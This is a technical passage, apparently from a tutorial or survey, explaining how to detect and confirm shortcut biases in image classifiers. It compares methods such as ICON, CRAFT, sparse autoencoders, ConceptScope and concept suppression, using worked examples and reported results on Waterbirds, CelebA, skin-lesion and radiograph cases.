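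With many correlated concepts, an ordinary regression becomes unstable, so ICON uses partial least squares (PLS). Let $H$ hold the activations and $C'$ the concepts and the outcome, with one row per image. PLS finds two sets of weights, $u$ and $v$, each of length 1, that maximise

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\;C'v)$$

Here $C'v$ is a weighted mixture of concepts, and $Hu$ is the pattern of activation that varies with it most strongly. PLS subtracts what this pair accounts for and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and activations.

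ICON then divides the credit for each pattern among the original concepts. It adds the concepts one at a time, in descending order of their squared weights in $v$, to a regression that predicts $Hu$. Each concept receives credit only for variance that the concepts added before it have not explained. ICON then scales these credits by the pattern's share of the layer's total variance and sums them over all patterns. Every concept and the outcome receive a share, and these shares plus an unexplained share add up to 1.

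We can see what the ranking does by returning to the audit set, where sex and income have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the layer's single number is now noisy, with sex explaining 50% of its variance and income having no effect of its own. Income alone would still explain 0.6² × 50% = 18% of the variance, because it is correlated with sex. The table leaves out the outcome and compares four ways of dividing the credit.

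| Method | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regression for each concept | 50% | 18% |
| Partial R² | 32% | 0% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 9% |
| ICON | 50% | 0% |

Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when you remove a concept from a regression on all the concepts. It correctly assigns income zero but undervalues sex, because income can explain some of the same variance. Shapley values average a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression, so income still gets a nonzero value. ICON gets both values right here because sex has the larger weight and enters first.

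### What a large unexplained share means

A probe scores each concept but doesn't show how much the list of concepts leaves out. ICON addresses this by reporting an unexplained share. According to Rane and colleagues, a large unexplained share can mean that the list is missing an important concept, or that the layer represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method misses. ICON cannot distinguish between these two causes.

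Inner layers hold many details that later layers discard, so a large share there does not by itself indicate a problem. In the skin-lesion networks described below, the share was about 80% or more in every inner layer examined, even though the list contained the planted shortcut. At the output, it was about 55% for a clean network and 42% for one with a shortcut. The output is more informative because variation there is variation in the prediction itself.

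### The test on simulated images

To compare ICON with other methods, Rane and colleagues needed networks for which they knew the right answer. They generated small images of coloured shapes and a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. The other 85 therefore had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. The team trained 90 networks in six scenarios, from one where the true signal played no part to others where it dominated. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

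A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance caused by changing that concept in the simulation. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, after scaling each set to add up to 1. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the importance was assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (separate regressions) |
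| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON's advantage came largely from ignoring concepts that merely correlated with important ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes' importance scores for such concepts grew at least eightfold, while ICON's grew by no more than a fifth. ICON also needed less data, with its error levelling off at about 250 images. One layer before the output, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match that error.

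Partial R² was slightly better at the output, where the activation is a single number, so an auditor who cares only about the prediction can use this simpler method. The comparison also favours methods that measure shares of variance, because the true importance was also a share of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of probes and CAVs partly reflect this difference in scale.

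### Skin-lesion networks with a planted artifact

For the next test, the team took the ISIC 2019 skin images and removed 795 that showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then pasted an artificial lens edge into 0%, 10%, and so on up to 90% of the melanomas, and trained one network on each version. They examined all ten networks on the same images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the artificial edge. ICON's importance for the lens edge at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut became stronger. These percentages are shares of what nine artifacts and nine diagnoses explained together, excluding what they left unexplained.

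Comparing layers showed the difference between a network that only contains the artifact and one that uses it. The lens accounted for part of the variance in the early layers of both the clean network and the one trained with 40% of melanomas altered, because it was in the images. It disappeared in the later layers of the clean network but persisted up to the output in the other.

To provoke false alarms, the team tested the clean network on nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network's training images did not contain the artifact, so the correct importance in its last two layers was zero. ICON's score stayed below 1% in every case, while the linear probe's score reached 12%.

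They then tested a correlation between two artifacts by adding a timestamp to images that already had the lens. The timestamp had not appeared in any network's training data, but the network they examined did rely on the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, with large jumps between similar sets of images, and pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%.

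### Two brain-imaging networks

The last experiment had no known right answer. The team trained two networks on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and examined them using 30 concepts, such as sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

One network distinguished people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported none, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance at the output to sex and almost none to drinking. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it flagged drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so its results left open whether the network had found a real sign of drinking in the brain.

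The team trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the original network's performance therefore depended on the link between sex and drinking, although the 3.3 percentage points above chance could reflect a weak real signal or another correlated concept.

The other network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope to detect disease from the gap between estimated and actual age, but this would not work if the estimate depended on the scanner or on social circumstances. At the output, ICON attributed 77% of the variance to actual age and less than 1% to all 30 concepts together. The probe's highest-ranked concepts after age were employment status, sex and reaction time.

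The team checked the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all. For six of these concepts, the team could build two test sets with the same ages, one in which the concept correlated with age and one in which it did not. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should have been larger on the second set. The average differences in error were at most 0.07 years, and none was significant.

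A more sensitive check tested whether each concept was still related to the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. The relation was significant for scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age. It was not significant for employment status, sex or income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

The separation was less clear than this suggests. Blood pressure, which both methods had ranked fifth, narrowly missed the threshold of 0.00625 with a p-value of 0.0065, and income had a p-value of 0.011. Test sets could not be compared for employment status, the probe's top concept, because some age groups had no retired people. The checks also cover only listed concepts, while 22% of the variance in estimated age remained unexplained. The unexplained part matters most here because the gap that might reveal disease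 consists largely of variation that actual age does not account for.

### When the stronger concept takes the credit

ICON's rule assumes that when two concepts share variance, the layer represents the stronger one. That was true in the example with sex and income, but a network can use both. Suppose the layer's number equals 0.5 times sex plus 0.4 times income plus noise, with all variables scaled to a variance of 1 and sex and income again correlated at 0.6. ICON then gives sex 55% and income 10%, although their effects are similar. Swapping the two coefficients would swap the shares. Shapley values, at 35% and 30%, describe this network better. Rane and colleagues chose their rule to limit false alarms, but it can miss concepts that the network uses.

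An audit can also attribute a tag's effect to the outcome. If the hospital tag and severe arthritis have a correlation of 0.95 in the audit set and severity ranks first, only about 10% of the tag's variance is left to explain anything, so a real shortcut can look negligible. The skin-lesion experiment does not rule this out, because it tested the learned shortcut on images where lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30 and used stronger correlations only for artifacts that the network had not learned. The engineer can reduce this risk by choosing an audit set in which tags are also common among mild cases.

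A linear method can also miss a concept that matters only in combination with another. Suppose an activation is high when an image shows either a tag or a metal implant, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. The average activation is then the same with and without a tag, and with and without an implant, so ICON gives each concept 0% and counts their joint effect as unexplained.

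### Why a share of variance is not an effect

The share of an activation's variance that a concept explains depends on how common the concept is. A tag that raises an activation by two standard deviations of the activation's other variation explains half of the variance if half of the images have the tag, but only about 4% if one in a hundred does, even though the effect on each tagged image is the same.

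The share of a layer's variance that a concept explains can be a misleading measure of how much the model uses it, even when concepts are equally common. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report two unrelated features of its input. The easy feature was a single input value, and the hard one was whether the sum of four values was odd. The network reported both with perfect accuracy on new data. In its next-to-last layer, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although each determined one of the two answers.

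This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. A small share in an inner layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unimportant, and ICON outperformed other methods most clearly in inner layers. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspicion with a separate test.

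ICON also depends on the auditor's list of concepts. If sex were missing from the list in the first example, ICON would attribute 18% to income and leave 82% unexplained. The auditor would see that something was missing but not what, and would suspect income, which the network does not use.

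## Finding a bias that nobody suspected

Concept discovery methods don't need a list of concepts, so the engineer can use them even if she has never noticed the hospital tag. They split a network's activations into directions that recur across many images, then show the images that activate each direction most strongly so a person can work out what those images share. A network can yield from ten to many thousands of directions, so most methods also rank them by how important or suspicious they seem.

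The simplest directions are the layer's own units, which PCX uses to find unusual predictions. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, so most discovery methods look for combinations of units.

### Matrix factorisation and CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) finds such combinations with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). To examine the class "severe arthritis", the engineer would collect every image that the network assigns to that class, including those it misclassifies, because leaving them out could hide a bias. She would cut the images into crops and record each crop's activations at one layer, averaged over positions. The layer must come after a ReLU so that no activation is negative.

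The activations of the crops form the rows of a matrix $A$. NMF approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller matrices that have no negative entries:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Suppose the layer has three numbers, and there are three crops that show a tag, a narrowed joint, and both together:

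$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&1\\2&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction for the tag is (2, 0, 1), the direction for the joint is (0, 1, 1), and the last crop contains one of each. If the method allowed negative numbers, it could also use the last crop and the joint as its directions and describe the tag as "the last crop minus the joint", which would mean little to a person. With real activations the fit is only approximate, and several factorisations can fit about equally well. To analyse a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and solves only for the amounts.

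For the ImageNet class "chain saw", two of the concepts appeared to be parts of the saw, the engine and the blade. The other four appeared to be a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Sometimes the crops for one concept seem to have nothing in common, because late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to the same class. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into finer ones. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Laypeople succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the finer ones. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

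CRAFT measures a concept's importance by multiplying the amounts of all concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and observing how the class score $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when the multipliers $M_{\sim i}$ of all the other concepts are fixed:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

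If the score is three times the amount of tag plus the amount of narrowed joint, and an image contains one unit of each, the index is 9/10 for the tag and 1/10 for the narrowed joint. Both indices would be the same if the tag lowered the score by three times its amount, so the index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

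Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. For a network with a simple bias in separating huskies from wolves, participants who saw explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, compared with 62.9% for those who didn't. For a network with subtler errors, which confuses red foxes with kit foxes, participants did worse with CRAFT (49.4%) than without it (58.8%).

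### Ranking concepts by the mistakes they explain

An importance score puts real signs of arthritis at the top of the list along with any shortcuts. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) instead rank concepts by how suspicious they are. They start from the same kind of factorisation and then examine the network's mistakes. The method needs an audit set with ordinary class labels, but no labels for tags or other suspected features.

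For the class "severe", a false negative is a severe case that the network puts in another class, and a false positive is a mild case that it grades as severe. Suppose the network relies partly on the joint and partly on the tag. A false negative probably shows a narrowed joint, because the disease is present, but may well lack a tag, so adding one would help correct the grade. A false positive probably lacks the joint damage but has a tag, so removing the tag would help.

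To find out which concepts a correction would add or remove, the method changes the activation $a$ and leaves the network's weights alone. It takes one step of size $d$ against the gradient of the loss, using the correct label $y$, and sets any negative numbers to zero:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L(a,y)$$

It then calculates the amounts of all concepts before and after the step and counts a concept as active if its amount is above zero. Let $E_{\text{FN}}$ be the increase in the share of false negatives where the concept is active, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ the decrease in the share of false positives where it is active. The bias score is their average:

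$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}})$$

In an invented case with 40 false negatives and 20 false positives, the tag stands out clearly:

| Concept | Active in false negatives, before and after | Active in false positives, before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 4, then 36 | 16, then 2 | (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75 |
| Narrowed joint | 30, then 36 | 4, then 1 | (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15 |

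Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55. They chose this threshold on Waterbirds, where they could use outlines of the birds to measure how much background each concept's crops contained. Concepts above 0.55 reliably showed background, which made up more than 80% of their crops on average.

The arithmetic also suggests why a value slightly above one half works. The team used the last layer before the class scores and a step size of 20,000. With two classes, the gradient at that layer has the same direction for every false negative and the opposite direction for every false positive, so after such a large step the activation depends far more on the network's weights than on the image. Suppose the step leaves a concept active in every false negative and in no false positive. If the concept was active in a share $q_{\text{FN}}$ of the false negatives and $q_{\text{FP}}$ of the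 false positives before the step, its score is $\tfrac12(1-q_{\text{FN}}+q_{\text{FP}})$. This exceeds 0.55 only if the concept was more common among the false positives by over 10 percentage points before the step. A real sign of the disease should be more common among the false negatives, because those are the cases with the disease.

### A clear result on Waterbirds and a weak one on CelebA

The team checked the flagged concepts by measuring how strongly each concept's activity correlated with the known bias, which is the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. They used the absolute value of the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, and averaged only the statistically significant correlations.

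| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged concepts per network | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Mean correlation with the known bias, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Mean correlation, other pairs of concept and bias | 0.154 | 0.124 |

The Waterbirds concepts were easy to recognise. The landbird concepts usually showed dense vegetation, and an automatic labelling program described them with words such as "bamboo". The waterbird concepts showed open water. Some concepts did not appear in all ten training runs. For example, autumn leaves appeared in about half of them and coastlines in about a fifth.

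On CelebA, the flagged concepts were hardly more related to gender than the others. They showed hair, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method based on small crops finds only partial signs of it. Suppressing the flagged concepts still improved accuracy on the worst group, so the network probably used some of them in a misleading way. But an auditor who saw only the crops could easily have missed that they were related to gender.

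In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, the method raised false alarms and missed real biases. In the biased version of the data, 95% of the images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. Networks trained on a version without this link should have had no biased concepts, but the method flagged 1.4 to 2.1 per network on average. The flagged concepts had a correlation with colour below 0.04. None scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have removed these false alarms but also missed more real biases.

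The digit 9 was grey, and the method did not flag this colour in any run on the biased networks. The team suspects that the networks treated grey as the default and barely encoded it. The method could miss a shortcut that consists of something absent, such as the lack of a tag on mild cases, in the same way.

The method also needs examples of the model's mistakes, so the audit set has to include images that break the pattern, such as severe cases without a tag.

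### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and the gradient method extract perhaps ten concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of them for all classes together. It turns an activation $z$ into a much longer list of units $f(z)$, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activation from that list:

$$f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}z),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}f(z)$$

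Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the units:

$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the units' values. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Each unit has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, so a good reconstruction from a few units describes the image in terms of a few concepts. The formula has no term for human judgment, so the units may not correspond to concepts that people would choose.

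### How ConceptScope sorts concepts

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to look for bias in labelled image collections. It trains the SAE on activations from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP divides each image into patches, so the SAE also shows where in the image a concept occurs. A language model describes each SAE unit from the images that activate it most, but the method doesn't use these descriptions to sort the concepts.

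For every class $y$ and concept $c$, ConceptScope measures whether the concept is needed to recognise the class and whether it is enough on its own. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the similarity that CLIP calculates between image $x$ and the name of the class. Necessity $N$ compares the whole image with a copy in which the concept's region is covered. Sufficiency $S$ compares a copy that shows only that region with the whole image. Both are averages over the images of the class:

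$$N=\operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)}\qquad S=\operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y\mid \text{only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". If covering the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.27, the shell's necessity is 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.9. Their average, the alignment score, is 1.2. If covering the sand lowers the similarity only to 0.29, and the sand alone gives 0.15, the alignment score for sand is about 0.77.

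The sorting rule combines this score with the concept's strength, which is its average activation over the images of the class:

| Type | Rule for a given class |
|---|---|
| Target | The alignment score is at least a set number of standard deviations above the average for the class |
| Bias | The concept is not a target, and its strength is at least one standard deviation above the average of all non-target concepts |
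| Other context | All remaining concepts |

In ImageNet, about 75% of the images labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. The shell is therefore a target concept, the beach is a bias concept, and underwater scenery is ordinary context.

The rule for bias compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, so the auditor still has to check, as with the sky behind the eagles, whether the concept is rarer in the other classes.

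### How accurately ConceptScope finds known biases

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets where each class has a known spurious attribute. For each attribute, they retrieved the ten test images that activated the suspected concept most strongly and counted how many showed the attribute. The share was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as it was for two earlier methods. On the harder dataset NICO++, it was between 72.9% and 74.0%, depending on the strength of the bias, compared with 60.0% to 66.7% for the best earlier method.

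ConceptScope also found associations that nobody had annotated in ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes. Mannequins often appeared with necklaces, bridegrooms were often in East Asian settings, and ice rinks were often in New York City. On average, a class had 2.45 bias concepts.

An alternative is to have a model caption every image and then search the captions. *SPELUNKA* (2026) extracts the things that each caption mentions, merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television", and records which things occur in each image. It then looks for things that a vision-language model wrongly links to a query. Captions give the auditor readable names immediately, but they often leave out details. When Choi and Lim used captions to recognise labelled attributes such as textures, backgrounds and emotions, the average F1 score was at most 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the SAE.

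A generator trained to propose useful concepts can describe images more specifically than general captions do. On skin images, *S²COPE* produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given the names of the coloured patches or labels for which images contained them. Filtering with these concepts found images containing artifacts at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. However, the team used patch labels to decide which groups of concepts to filter on.

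### A bias in the data need not be a shortcut

ConceptScope describes the dataset, not the audited model. Its activations and similarities all come from CLIP, so its result for sea turtles would be the same whether or not the audited network relied on beaches. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines the data and the model separately. It counts an attribute as an artifact of the data if the attribute changes the probability of a label, and then tests which of these artifacts the classifier exploits.

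An auditor can start to examine the model itself by comparing its accuracy on different groups of test images. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet test images into four groups according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual for the class. All 34 networks they examined tended to be most accurate when both concepts were strong and least accurate when both were weak. Accuracy was also lower when only the bias concept was weak, which suggests that the networks used the surroundings, although images with unusual surroundings may be harder for other reasons too.

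The engineer would need a different SAE for the radiographs. Choi and Lim advise training it on images from the relevant field, possibly with a more suitable network than CLIP. If that network does not represent hospital tags, no SAE can recover them from its activations.

### Spurious links in a network's weights

In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng, in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, described a way to look for shortcuts inside an audited vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It turns each layer's input into a few active concepts, then uses the concepts from that layer and all earlier ones to reproduce part of the layer's output.

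Each concept $s$ has vectors $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ that it adds to later layers $l$, and each concept $t$ has a vector $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ that detects it. The strength of the link from $s$ to $t$ is their dot product, summed over the layers between them:

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

Once the transcoder is trained, these links are the same for every image. Together they form a concept circuit, a map of which concepts can strengthen which others.

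To find a shortcut, Chen and colleagues choose the concept that most influences a class's score and look at the concepts linked to it. They consider a link spurious if it is strong but the two concepts are rarely active together in images of the class. They found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which an earlier study had identified as spurious. If a concept often appears with the class but has only a weak link, the network makes little use of it.

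This rule requires a set of images in which the spurious feature is rare. Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections for this purpose, and the engineer would need severe cases from hospitals without tags.

Strong links between concepts that rarely occur together can also be meaningless, because concepts share the same limited set of numbers and interfere with one another. To correct for this, the team multiplied each link's weight by how often the two concepts are active together in the data. They then took the ten concepts with the strongest corrected links and set each to its average value, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on 50 classes from 60% to 22%. Choosing the ten by uncorrected weights lowered it only to 48%. This suggests that the corrected links reflect what the network uses, but the test covered links in general, not specifically those flagged as spurious. The evidence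 for those consists of examples from two classes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Naming and judging the concepts

With all of these methods, a person must decide what a concept means and whether the network should use it. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) trained an SAE on a network that locates objects in photographs and inspected the 64 strongest examples for each unit. One unit responded to hands and was often active when the network predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was absent or unclear. A person had to recognise the hands, notice the predictions and conclude that the network might be using the hand to predict the object.

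The images that illustrate a concept can also be ambiguous. One flagged concept for "blond" in CelebA showed long blond hair. The network is right to use this concept if it represents the colour, but not if it represents the length, which is a sign of gender. Looking at more crops does not reveal which one it represents, because both appear in the same crops.

### Units that do not match human concepts

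*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes three ways in which an SAE's units can differ from human concepts. One concept can split into several units, as when "striped belly" becomes one unit for stripes and another for bellies. A general unit can fail to activate in cases that a more specialised unit covers. Concepts that usually occur together can merge into one unit. A hospital tag might therefore be split among units for letters, metal and dark corners, none of which looks alarming alone, or share a unit with the signs of severe arthritis.

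A mismatch can also come from the human annotations. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found units for ships' masts, which the annotations of object parts did not include, and for the blaze on a dog's face, which the annotations did not mark separately. They also criticise methods such as CRAFT for assuming that a concept belongs to one class and fits into a small patch, since neither is true of a scanner's effect on the whole image.

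Using an SAE with more units (a larger dictionary) does not reliably solve the problem. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They measured how well groups of units matched human labels, then checked whether the matching units switched on or off as they should between pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast.

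For one common type of SAE, the match with the bird labels kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained units that correlated with the labels but did not represent the attribute itself. On everyday scenes, most SAE types responded less to the edits beyond roughly 1,000 units. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The best size probably depends on the data, and ConceptScope's much larger dictionary was also trained on far more images.

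Some common quality scores would not have revealed this. One was similar for trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random numbers, and another was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. All the SAEs also matched the bird labels much less closely than linear probes trained on those labels. So once the engineer suspects the tag, she should label some examples and fit a probe instead of relying on the SAE unit that led her to it.

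### Are the discovered concepts faithful to the network?

Clear and recognisable concepts can still misrepresent how the network reaches its predictions. An explanation is faithful if one can use it to reproduce the network's output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier measurements made discovered concepts look more faithful than they are.

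Some of those measurements remove a concept and record how much the score falls. Fel and colleagues did this to show that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV's sensitivities do. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations unlike any the network normally receives.

Other measurements do reproduce the output, but they rely on a network that the reader of the explanation does not have. The measure from ICE, another method based on NMF, rebuilds the full activation and passes it through the rest of the original network, without using the importance scores. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network with about a million parameters, and that network can account for much of the match with the output.

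Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, allows only a weighted sum. If $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in an image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the reconstructed class score is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and reconstructed class probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. To compare the measures, the team used the weights of a network's last layer as a perfect explanation, then randomised the importance scores, and then the directions as well. For the two older measures, the table shows how often the reconstruction predicted the same class as the network.

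| Explanation | Agreement, ICE's measure | Agreement, ConceptSHAP's measure | Error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importance | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Entirely random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's measure gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. Only SURF's error rose at each step.

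The team then used SURF to evaluate seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The SAE had the lowest error, at 0.195. ICE had an error of 0.628. CRAFT's was 0.878, almost as high as that of the entirely random explanation, although its reconstruction still predicted the same class as the network for 90.6% of the images. One reason for these high errors is that CRAFT and ICE extract each class's concepts only from images of that class, so they describe images of other classes badly. Giving CRAFT more concepts brought little or no improvement.

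SURF is an especially hard test for CRAFT because it uses the importance scores as weights. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance and have no sign, so they weren't designed to reproduce a class score. SURF also covers only a network's last layer. An auditor can notice that one of the concepts for "severe arthritis" is a hospital tag without reproducing every class score. But if five concepts leave out most of what determines the prediction, the tag could be among the omissions, and a list of five plausible signs of arthritis would be weak evidence that the network has no shortcut.

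## Confirming a suspected bias and finding the affected images

Suppose the TCAV score for the hospital tag is high, and most of the training images behind several wrong grades have a tag. Both findings suggest that the network relies on the tag, but they could also arise if it relies on image features from a scanner that is always used with the tag. The engineer hasn't yet changed the tag to see whether the grades change, so the network's reliance on it is still a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, changing only the tag will change the grades.

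She can make that change by adding the tag to images that lack it, suppressing the tag's direction inside the network, or training a new network on data in which the tag no longer accompanies severe arthritis.

### Adding the feature to clean images

Adding the tag takes only image-editing software and the network's predictions, so even an outside auditor can do it. Adebayo and colleagues measure the effect with the spurious score. They start from images that lack the feature and that the network does not assign to the linked class, which is the class the feature accompanies in the training data. They add the feature to each image and count how many move to that class:

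$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{images that move to the linked class with the feature}}{\text{clean images not predicted as the linked class}}$$

Suppose the engineer has 200 untagged radiographs that the network does not grade as severe. She pastes the tag into each one, and the network now grades 176 of them as severe. The score is 176/200 = 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every feature they planted. They needed clear-cut networks for their experiments. An auditor should not treat 0.85 as a safety limit, because a network with a score of 0.4 would still change two grades in five to severe when the tag was added.

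A high score proves that this edit changes the output, but part of the effect may come from the editing itself, because any conspicuous change can disturb a prediction. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) at first compared suspected features with minor edits such as flipping the image or shifting its colours. Alavi also tested placebos, which are edits of the same kind as the suspected one that should not matter, such as replacing one water background with another. Under the first comparison, 10 of 30 placebos passed as confirmed shortcuts. When Alavi used placebos as the comparison instead, none of them passed. The engineer could paste in a blank patch of the same size and see how many of the 176 grades still switch.

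A low score is only informative if the edit worked. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding a black timestamp to a dark photograph barely changed the activations. Alavi had a generative model edit photographs and a second model check the results, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. Edits can also fail by damaging the object. Another system Alavi tested learned to paint over the object, and its automatic checker still accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. A changed prediction on such an image is not evidence of a shortcut, so someone has to look at a sample of the edited images before trusting the score.

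### Suppressing a concept inside the network

The engineer cannot paste a patient's sex into a radiograph, but she may be able to remove its direction from the activations. This requires access to the inside of the network but no training. Vitry and colleagues did it with the concepts that their gradient method had flagged. If $u_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in an activation $a$, $w_k$ is its direction and $B$ is the set of flagged concepts, the new activation is

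$$a'=a-\sum_{k\in B}u_k w_k$$

They then stretch $a'$ back to the length of $a$ and compute the class scores with the last layer. In the earlier factorisation example, the crop with both a tag and a narrowed joint had the activation (2, 1, 2). Subtracting the tag's direction, (2, 0, 1), leaves the joint's direction, (0, 1, 1). Stretching this gives about (0, 2.1, 2.1).

As a control, the team suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives average results over ten training runs.

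| Suppressed concepts | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Flagged | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

Suppression raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Methods that retrain with group labels reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds, though with a larger network, and 81% to 89% on CelebA. Suppression is therefore more useful for testing for a bias than for fixing it.

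On Waterbirds the test is convincing. Removing the flagged background concepts helped the birds on unusual backgrounds, and removing random concepts did not.

The CelebA result is harder to interpret because the flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender. The gain suggests that these directions carried something that misled the network about the worst group, but that could have been hair length, make-up or a dark background rather than gender. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with a shortcut. Suppressing concepts that support "not blond" makes the network call more people blond, women as well as men, and accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 81.3% to 86.4%. An auditor could check this by lowering the threshold for "blond" in the original network until it predicts "blond" as often as the edited one, then comparing the two networks' accuracy on the worst group.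 Random suppression on CelebA also gave such different results between runs that it is uncertain whether suppressing the flagged concepts works better.

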